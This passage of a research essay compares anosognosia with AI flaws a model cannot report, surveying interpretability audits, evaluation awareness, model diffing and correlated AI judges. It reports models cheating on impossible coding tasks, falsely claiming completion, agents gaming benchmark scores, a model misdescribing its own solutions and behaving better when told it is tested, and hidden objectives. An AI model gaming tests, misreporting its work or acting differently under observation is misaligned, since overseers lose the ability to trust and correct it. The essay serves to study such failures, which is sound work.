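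Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already had most of the information behind the extra reports in a usable form and needed only a slight push to report it. On a smaller model, even a very small adapter attached at one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. The AuditBench models also support this conclusion, since many of them readily confessed before they were trained not to.

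A more relevant experiment for self-concealing flaws reversed the order of training. Normally, the researchers train the adapter on copies of the original model and then use it on a model that has acquired something new. This time, they first put a hidden behaviour into the original model, so every copy had it and the adapter was never trained to report it. Correct reports fell from 22% to 8% of responses for one behaviour they tested and from 26% to 10% for the other. Without the adapter, these models never reported the behaviour, so the adapter had not simply learned to treat whatever was always there as normal. But it was much less effective when the behaviour was there from the start, as a flaw from a model's first training would be.

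### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders, the tools that turn activations into English descriptions and back, don't need labelled examples of flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. They prepare one to write descriptions and the other to rebuild activations, using summaries that another model wrote. They then train both to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one:

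error = ‖*h* − rebuild(describe(*h*))‖²

They report that their finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

Their most convincing success involved early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained anything that plausibly suggested it. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but when the researchers replaced it with champagne, the model still answered in Russian. Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned another.

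The descriptions led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer that someone had forgotten to translate. A model that learned from these would look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed their guess independently of the descriptions.

Another case comes close to the comparator. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. From the outside, it could have failed to notice the mismatch, or noticed and kept quiet. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and that it registered a discrepancy only as it wrote the answer. A separate method, which traces how components influence the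 output, confirmed that both numbers reached the final step and that the model's own had more influence. A patient who reports the movement she planned instead of the one her senses registered may be doing something similar, but no scan can yet show how much each contributed to her answer. (The model, unlike the patient, was right.)

Autoencoders also helped with the hidden-objective model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI auditors who had autoencoders but not the training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without autoencoders, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for studying activations. Even with autoencoders, the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts, on a model whose makers knew what was wrong with it.

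### Does a good description explain anything?

Šekrst and Geld's objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining it is about how training scores these tools. In their example, a description lists words that occur with an activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the words to rebuild the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score, and a false claim could do just as well. The swap from Texas to California could have failed if the explanation had been wrong, but a successful reconstruction doesn't test what the activation does.

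Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence on the other side. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so truth seems to matter. But false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this if the score rose with closeness to the subject and truth helped only because true claims tend to be closest. All the claims in this experiment were about the text the model had read, not the model's reasons.

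However, researchers can use the tools in a proper intervention. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number in a prompt that also included a rule rewarding even numbers, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the description of the model's activations so that even numbers were penalized, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influenced the choice, but they doubt this shows that the state was a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions might have had the same effect.

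The objection seems right about the score, and it matters most when there is no other way to confirm a description. The developers found the untranslated answers in the training data, so nobody has to rely on the description alone. They can't look up whether a commercial model has a hidden objective, which is the kind of question auditors most want the tool to answer.

The part that writes the descriptions is a copy of the model, which creates a further problem for detecting self-concealing flaws. In the hidden-objective game, some descriptions named the invented Oxford study, although the text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. The copy had inherited that information from the original model. It may have identified the study from the activations, or the activations may have triggered the information it had inherited. This is an advantage for catching a deceptive model, since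 a copy trained for a different task may reveal what the original withholds. But if the flaw is in what the model understands, the copy may share it, which is the problem of shared-substrate monitoring again.

Suppose a model reads "not prohibited" as "prohibited", so its activations represent a ban. The copy that describes those activations has the same flaw, so it could use either phrase to mean a ban. If it writes "not prohibited", the second copy, which rebuilds the activations from the description, also reads the phrase as a ban and reproduces the original activations perfectly. The score is excellent, and a human reader wrongly concludes that the model understood the clause. No one has reported such a case, but the scoring does not rule it out. A probe is safer in this respect because it is a simple sum rather than a copy of the model, but someone has to think of double negatives before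 building it.

### Knowing where to look, and having permission

A neurologist examining a patient with anosognosia can see that an arm doesn't move, but the developers of a model may have no symptom to start from. They could, in principle, read a description of every activation, but an autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each one. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, this makes it impractical to cover every position in a text of more than about ten thousand tokens. Developers also have to choose which layer to examine, and the choice can affect what they find. In the hidden-objective game, descriptions from tools trained at a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from tools trained at a later layer mentioned only particular biases.

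Investigators can miss the right clue even when a tool finds it. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out components for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was an excellent hint, but the AI investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool raised their success from 1 run in 16 to 8 with another model, which is sceptical of AI regulation, because components about regulation led them to ask about it. Taylor and colleagues found that human experts also struggled. In the first round of their game, a team that could probe activations classified only one of five models correctly.

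These methods require a model's weights, or at least its activations, and companies that sell access to their models seldom share either. When Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in June and July 2025, Anthropic used OpenAI's public developer interface, which returns a model's answers but not its activations. Much of this research uses openly available models such as Llama, partly because their weights are public.

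Sheshadri's results suggest that outsiders can still learn a lot by asking a model questions, because the best questioning tools did better than those that read or altered activations. But some of the questioning tools need more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window allows, such as making the model continue raw text or write the user's next message. And an outside auditor who gets a suspicious answer can't examine the activations that produced it, or swap one component and rerun the prompt, unless the developer helps.

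## Can repeated tests expose a flaw that the system cannot report?

Neurologists can anaesthetise one half of a patient's brain for a few minutes, which paralyses the opposite arm and often leaves the patient unaware of the paralysis. This lets them test the same person before, during and after. Strokes make poor experiments because they happen once, in a place that nobody chose, and doctors have rarely examined the patient beforehand.

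The procedure is called the Wada test after Juhn Wada, the Japanese doctor who developed it in the late 1940s. *History of the Wada Test* (Loring and Meador, 2019) describes an early patient, a cook at an American army base. A drunken soldier who claimed he could shoot the cook's cap off had shot him in the head. Wada injected a barbiturate into an artery in the cook's neck to end his repeated seizures. The seizures stopped at once, but for a while the cook could not speak or move one side of his body. Surgeons later began using the test before epilepsy operations to learn which hemisphere controls a patient's language.

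*Carotid Sodium Amobarbital Injection*, a guide to the procedure, describes a practice run that shows what the patient can normally do. She then lies on her back, raises both arms, wiggles her fingers and starts to count. Without warning, the surgeon injects the drug, and within seconds the arm opposite the injected hemisphere falls to the bed. After a right-hemisphere injection, most patients can still talk, so the examiner can ask what has happened to the left arm.

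### Half a brain, switched off for minutes

*Anosognosia and asomatognosia during intracarotid amobarbital inactivation* (Meador, Loring and colleagues, 2000) reports on 62 patients studied while amobarbital was acting on the hemisphere that does not control language, usually the right. Of these patients, 88% were unaware of their paralysis. At some point 82% failed to recognise their own hand, and those patients always took it for someone else's.

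Strokes cause unawareness much less often. One likely reason is that unawareness seems to depend on several networks failing together. The drug disables a large part of a hemisphere at once, while many strokes spare some of those networks. Timing may also contribute, since Wada patients answer within minutes of losing the use of the arm, and unawareness after a stroke is most common early on.

Of the last 32 patients, who answered extra questions, 72% thought that both their arms were in the air, yet 31% pointed to the spot on the table where the paralysed arm lay. These figures total more than 100%, so at least one patient must have done both. Like some of Moro's stroke patients, such a patient has information that her self-report leaves out.

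Researchers have also used the Wada test to check explanations of anosognosia. If the comparator account is right, unaware patients should feel the paralysed arm moving. In *Dissociation of anosognosia and phantom movement during the Wada test* (2000), Lu, Barrett and colleagues looked for these phantom movements in nine patients. Only some of the patients who were unaware of their weakness felt them, so the illusion of movement can't be the whole explanation.

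In *Anosognosia: Examining the Disconnection Hypothesis*, Adair and colleagues (1997) tested neurologist Norman Geschwind's older idea that the left hemisphere, which produces speech, is cut off from information about the left arm. If so, giving it that information should restore awareness. They tried this on 32 patients during right-hemisphere anaesthesia, and it failed with 19. For the other 13, trying to move the arm seemed to matter more than looking at it. This result counts against the simplest comparator account, which implies that trying to move should strengthen the illusion. It also differs from the case of LM, who recognised her paralysis while watching a video and not trying to move.

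### Unaware at the time, or forgetful afterwards?

An anaesthetic injection into the left hemisphere usually takes away speech as well as paralysing the right arm, so examiners comparing the two hemispheres have to wait until the drug wears off to interview patients. In *Dissociation of anosognosia for hemiplegia and aphasia during left-hemisphere anesthesia* (1995), Breier and colleagues used videotapes of such interviews with 54 patients. More patients were unaware of their paralysis after right-hemisphere anaesthesia than after left. Unawareness of paralysis and unawareness of lost speech could also occur separately, which suggests that the brain monitors movement and speech separately.

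But a patient who says afterwards that her arm was fine may have noticed the weakness and forgotten it. Adair and colleagues (1995), in *Anosognosia During Intracarotid Barbiturate Anesthesia*, therefore questioned patients both during and after right-hemisphere anaesthesia. Statistically equivalent proportions were unaware of the weakness at both times, and the researchers concluded that the patients had failed to notice it rather than forgotten it.

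In *Awareness of and memory for arm weakness during intracarotid sodium amytal testing* (1995), Carpenter and colleagues questioned nine patients while the left arm was weak. Five were unaware of the weakness. Four were aware of it, but three of them could not recall it later. If the researchers had asked only afterwards, eight of the nine would probably have looked unaware.

A generally poor memory doesn't explain this. Among patients whose memory worked normally under the drug, 87% later recalled a weak right arm and only 22% a weak left one. Carpenter's group suggest that the right hemisphere has a special role in both noticing and remembering such weakness. On that view, the anaesthetic would remove both the awareness of the weakness and the later memory of it.

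*Anosognosia During the Intracarotid Amobarbital (Wada) Test Is Unrelated to Memory Score* (Van Ness, Agostini and colleagues, 2002), a larger study, found no difference between left and right injections. The researchers asked about the paralysis after 140 injections, and patients recalled it after only seven, five of them on the left. With so few patients recalling it, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers note that some earlier studies used a different drug, but Carpenter's patients also received amobarbital and showed a large difference.

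Neurology has a few controlled experiments on unawareness, but they have limits. Nearly all the patients are candidates for epilepsy surgery, whose brains may be unusual. Loring and Meador note that seizures early in life can shift language to the other hemisphere. The drug reaches all the tissue the artery supplies, so nobody can anaesthetise a comparator without also anaesthetising the tissue around it. The number of patients is also shrinking, because many hospitals now locate language with brain scans instead.

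### Implanting a flaw on purpose

AI researchers can decide what to break. They train a chosen flaw into a model and then test whether the model, or anyone else, can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies of biology. (The model in the auditing game was one.) The method also suits a flaw that the model cannot detect. For the misread double negatives, an experiment could go like this:

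1. Take a model that reads double negatives correctly, and keep a checkpoint.
2. Train a copy on examples that treat "not prohibited" as "prohibited", mixed with ordinary text so that little else changes.
3. Give both models the same contracts to translate, then ask each to check its work.
4. Repeat the check with one thing changed, for instance by presenting the translation as somebody else's.

Researchers can test the checkpoint as often as they want, which is like being able to test the patient as she was before her stroke. They also know which answers are wrong, because they created the error. A model starts each conversation with no memory of earlier trials unless someone supplies it. Most of Besharati's patients heard praise before criticism, but researchers could test a model in both orders from an identical starting point.

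Researchers can also repeat a trial on a model thousands of times. Five of Carpenter's nine patients (56%) were unaware, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 86%. If a model missed its error in 5,000 of 9,000 independent runs, the uncertainty would be about one percentage point either way. Those runs would still be like 9,000 tests of a single patient, so researchers would need to test more models to learn about models in general.

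Repetition also helps to catch rare failures. If a failure occurs independently in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A failure that happens once in a thousand runs has a 10% chance of appearing in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000.

### Identical prompts, different answers

Rerunning a prompt can produce different answers even when the temperature, the setting for randomness, is zero. At that setting the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so every answer should be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which researchers asked a large Qwen3 model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them said that he was born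 in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 is rounded away and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. Occasionally the tiny difference changes which word the model ranks highest, and everything after that word may change too.

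Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers then built the idea into SGLang, a widely available program for running models. Someone who rents a model over the internet usually can't control how it runs these calculations.

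*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips can also change a model's output, especially for reasoning models. A small rounding difference early in a long chain of reasoning can change the steps that follow and affect the model's accuracy. If a flaw seems to shrink slightly after a repair, the researchers should make sure they used the same hardware for the tests before and after.

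Exact repetition helps researchers trace a particular mistake, because they can change a single activation and know that any difference in the answer came from that change. To measure how often mistakes happen, they have to vary the prompts or sample the model's words partly at random, since a thousand identical answers to one prompt provide no more information than one.

### When nobody knows the right answer

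The formula for catching rare failures assumes that someone recognises a failure when it appears. Let *q* be the chance of that. The chance of catching at least one failure is then:

chance = 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

For a paralysed arm, *q* is close to 1, because people around the patient can see the paralysis without medical training, even though she is unaware of it. Suppose instead that an AI system overrates a certain kind of weak argument when it judges difficult research. If one report in a thousand contains the resulting error and reviewers notice such an error one time in a hundred, they have only a 3% chance of catching it at least once in 3,000 reports. More reports would raise that chance, but not if the reviewers never notice this kind of error.

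In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider this kind of error the main danger in a popular plan to have AI systems do more and more of the research on AI safety. They assume for the sake of argument that the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a set of test results reveals about the next, more capable system.

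People make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, although they had no good evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory later led physicists to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually recovers from such errors because later work exposes them, but they doubt that this will work for judging whether a powerful AI is safe, because the first clear sign of an error could be a disaster after the AI is released.

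One way round the problem is to set tasks with a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of such tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. Any claim of success on these tasks must be false, so the graders don't have to judge subtle work. But someone has to know that the task is impossible, and with an open research question, perhaps nobody does.

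Implanted flaws have a similar weakness, because they give researchers ground truth only about the flaws they implanted. Bowkis and colleagues count model organisms among the stand-ins that researchers use because they can't measure an advanced system's safety directly. Someone still has to judge whether a method that finds an implanted flaw would also find one that nobody planned. It may not, since Shenoy's adapter worked much less well on behaviours that were already in the original model.

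### Ten failures with a score attached

Automated research works much better when the failures are already measurable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to repair in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, flattering agreement with the user, and confident answers to questions the model can't answer. Most of the agents' work went like this:

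1. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier research on one fault.
2. Each agent proposes a training method, and a second AI checks its code for forbidden shortcuts.
3. The agent trains the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip.
4. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.
5. The agents see one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

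The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 points out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it failed to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

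The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also improved the models' scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

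Chen's group flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers could catch the cheating because they knew what an honest attempt looked like and had set the rules in advance.

The agents' success depended almost entirely on knowing the faults beforehand. Chen and colleagues chose faults that other researchers had already defined and built benchmarks for, so *q* was high before the agents started. Even so, methods trained against only one benchmark did not carry over to others. The unseen benchmark was a new measure of the same fault, and the further audits also looked for faults on the list, so none of this tested whether the agents could discover a fault that nobody had named.

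Chen and colleagues write that without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to improve against. They suggest, among other things, training a model to forecast new faults, using faults found in earlier generations of AI systems as examples. That could work for faults that are invisible in a weak model and become obvious in a stronger one. But the examples could include only faults that somebody eventually noticed, so the forecasting model could not learn from any that stayed hidden.

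Still, a self-concealing flaw may be quick to repair if someone can find and measure it. In a further experiment in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training examples for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. By contrast, doctors can see the patients' paralysis at once but often can't reverse it.

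### When the system recognises the test

A benchmark can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A patient in a Wada test knows she is being tested, but this doesn't enable her to lift her paralysed arm. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so its score may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six openly available models for recognition that they were being tested. They built a probe from pairs of prompts, one stating that the model was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They then tried it on real users' messages and on questions from an honesty benchmark. Given one of each, the probe distinguished them more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% for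 guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the answer would contain one.

Here too, the system contains information that is missing from its self-report. But users' messages and benchmark questions also differ in subject and style, and the probe may have detected some of those differences.

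Comparing models is difficult too. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), from the research group LASR Labs, reports that rankings of models by evaluation awareness can depend on which model wrote the examples of ordinary use. A question that brings out this ability in one model may also produce results little better than chance in another.

In a study for OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models heeded warnings that appeared during a long task, and compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, though one might expect models to behave better when a task looks like a test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

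The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then changed one thing at a time. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised their scores substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered them. Six models is a small sample, and the tests only approximately matched real use, but this last experiment is good evidence that a model's guess about a test's purpose can change its behaviour.

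One newer model does seem to behave better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The author calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. The result also need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line tells the model what the benchmark measures as well as that it is a benchmark.

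In the same author's wider tests, Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the tasks, and the few runs that the automated grader marked as cheating looked at first like grading mistakes. On closer inspection, the model had misdescribed its own solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. A reader who trusted the model's account would have dismissed the grader's correct result as an error.

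Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see what changes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of doing this by altering that model's activations. The model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions, which suggests that ordinary tests make it look somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic offers another explanation, that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse in real conversations too, in which case the researchers had disabled a useful safeguard. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness, with only modest effects on behaviour.

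More realistic tests would help, but they are getting harder to build. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of its models recognises tests more easily, and that an environment which seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. A model can recognise even a simulation based on real conversations as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Automated researchers may also reveal a test through carelessness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that saves a test for secret scheming as "scheming_test.py", a file name that the model under test can read.

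Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem for detecting deception than for detecting a self-concealing flaw. A deceptive model that recognises a test can translate the contract correctly and go back to mistranslating later, but a model that misreads every double negative can't read them correctly even when it knows it is being tested. Recognising a test could still hide a milder version of the flaw if it made the model check its work more carefully than usual. One of Tsui's models corrected most of the errors in its own replies when it wrote out its reasoning, and very few when it didn't. A model that reasons at length only when it suspects a test could therefore pass easily and still leave most of its errors uncorrected in ordinary work.

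## What changes when the flawed system can be copied?

To learn what a patient was like before a stroke, a neurologist has to read medical records or ask the family. Records seldom describe how well the patient judged her own abilities, and relatives' memories can be unreliable. Developers who kept a checkpoint from before the flaw appeared can test the earlier system directly.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

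Suppose the translation model read double negatives correctly until extra training on legal documents taught it to misread them. The developers have the current model and a checkpoint from before that training translate the same lease. In one translation the tenant may sublet, and in the other she may not. Anyone who reads both can see that they conflict, even without knowing the language of the original. A competent translator has to decide which is right, but nobody has to rely on the flawed model to report a problem.

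Researchers have automated such comparisons. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes collecting two models' answers to the same prompts and having a language model suggest how they differ, which works even when the weights are private. If researchers can also see the probabilities each model gives to possible next words, they can find changes that the answers don't show. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that became more probable after extra training, and finds traces of the training even in text on unrelated subjects. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares activations instead. It presents its method as a way to find differences nobody was looking for, but only as a first step before other checks.

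A clean checkpoint also lets developers undo the damage. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Three days later, the company began returning users to an earlier version, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company was testing repairs in the meantime. Doctors cannot restore a patient's brain to an earlier state or test treatments on a copy of it.

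Developers can also question copies separately. They can tell one copy that its translation contains an error and tell another nothing, whereas once a patient has heard that her arm is paralysed, nobody can question her as she was before. But agreement between copies is much weaker evidence than agreement between witnesses. Police interview witnesses separately because people who haven't conferred are unlikely to invent the same story. Two copies of a model can easily invent the same story because they have the same weights. Every copy of Claude would probably give much the same false account of carrying the 1.

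Comparing a model with an earlier saved version, or checkpoint, can expose a flaw only if the checkpoint predates it. If developers have a test for the flaw, and the flaw persists once it appears, they can find such a checkpoint by testing the middle one in the series, keeping the half in which the flaw must have appeared, and repeating. A thousand checkpoints require about ten tests. Without a test, developers can only pick a checkpoint and look for differences. If that checkpoint already misreads double negatives, for example, both versions will make the same error when translating a lease, and the comparison won't reveal it.

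A harmless habit in OpenAI's models illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that its models increasingly mentioned goblins because training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and the habit spread to other personalities. *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's answers as training examples.

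OpenAI had begun work on GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblin habit. To get a control without the habit for that model, the company would have had to go back several versions, to one from before the habit started. Employees reported the goblins because they were easy to spot, but a misreading of double negatives could last through as many versions without anyone noticing.

### When the examiner has the flaw too

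A stroke damages the patient's brain but not the examining neurologist's, whereas a flaw in a model's weights is in every copy. A company might use some copies to translate contracts, others to review the translations, and others to write training examples for the next model. If the translator misreads double negatives, the reviewers will too, and the next model will learn from the errors they miss. Adding more copies therefore doesn't change *s*, the share of errors that the checker can't detect, in the earlier formula for undetected errors.

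A reviewer model from another developer may still make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. In the ranking with 71 models, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In the ranking with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

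When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

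Random choice is a low standard, though, because multiple-choice questions usually include a tempting wrong answer that two people who had never met might both choose. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figures, because every model that gave the right answer would seem to have made the same error. That would affect accurate models most, since they make few real errors. The figures may therefore overstate how much the models have in common. Still, a reviewer that chooses the same wrong answer as the translator would miss the error, whatever the reason for the match.

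*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from research published in 2014 on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the questions would have to be very unusual to explain all of it.

Shared errors also reduce the value of a panel. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r* between each pair, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly:

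effective number = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

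A majority vote among models can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison favors the single model, because nobody can tell which model is best without an answer key. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, and while some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, others came from real knowledge that the majority outvoted.

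### Judges that overrate models like themselves

A judge that shares a model's errors will also give it too high a score. Suppose the judge has no answer key and accepts every answer that matches its own. The model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 56 of those answers. It also accepts 10 of the 40 wrong answers because it gave the same ones itself. The model therefore scores 66 instead of 60.

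Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model as a judge and found that these models overrated models weaker than themselves. In some cases, the judges overrated weaker models from their own company the most. They underrated stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour similar models in general, whichever company made them. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what chance would produce:

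similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. The full version of the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

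Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The researchers calculated similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since a weak model is both unlike a good judge and often wrong. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly (51%, compared with 41%).

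Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They don't claim that similarity causes the biased judging. To show that, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do so. The models they tested are now old, but Hossain and colleagues found substantial correlations among leading models in 2026 too.

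Similarity also matters when one model is trained on another's answers. When Goel's group trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. A successor that learns from a near-copy of itself loses much of that benefit.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model that writes training data for its successor may pass on more than its visible mistakes. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning, in research that *Nature* published the following year. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of it. The basic experiment goes like this:

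1. The researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. Another model, the student, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student tends to name the teacher's favourite. A control student, trained on lists from a model without the instruction, shows the effect of number training alone. Cloud's group also tried teachers and students with different base models, the starting points from which developers train several versions. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for owls did not pass from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 to a student based on Qwen. If the lists contained information about owls that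 any model could learn from, the Qwen student should have picked up the preference.

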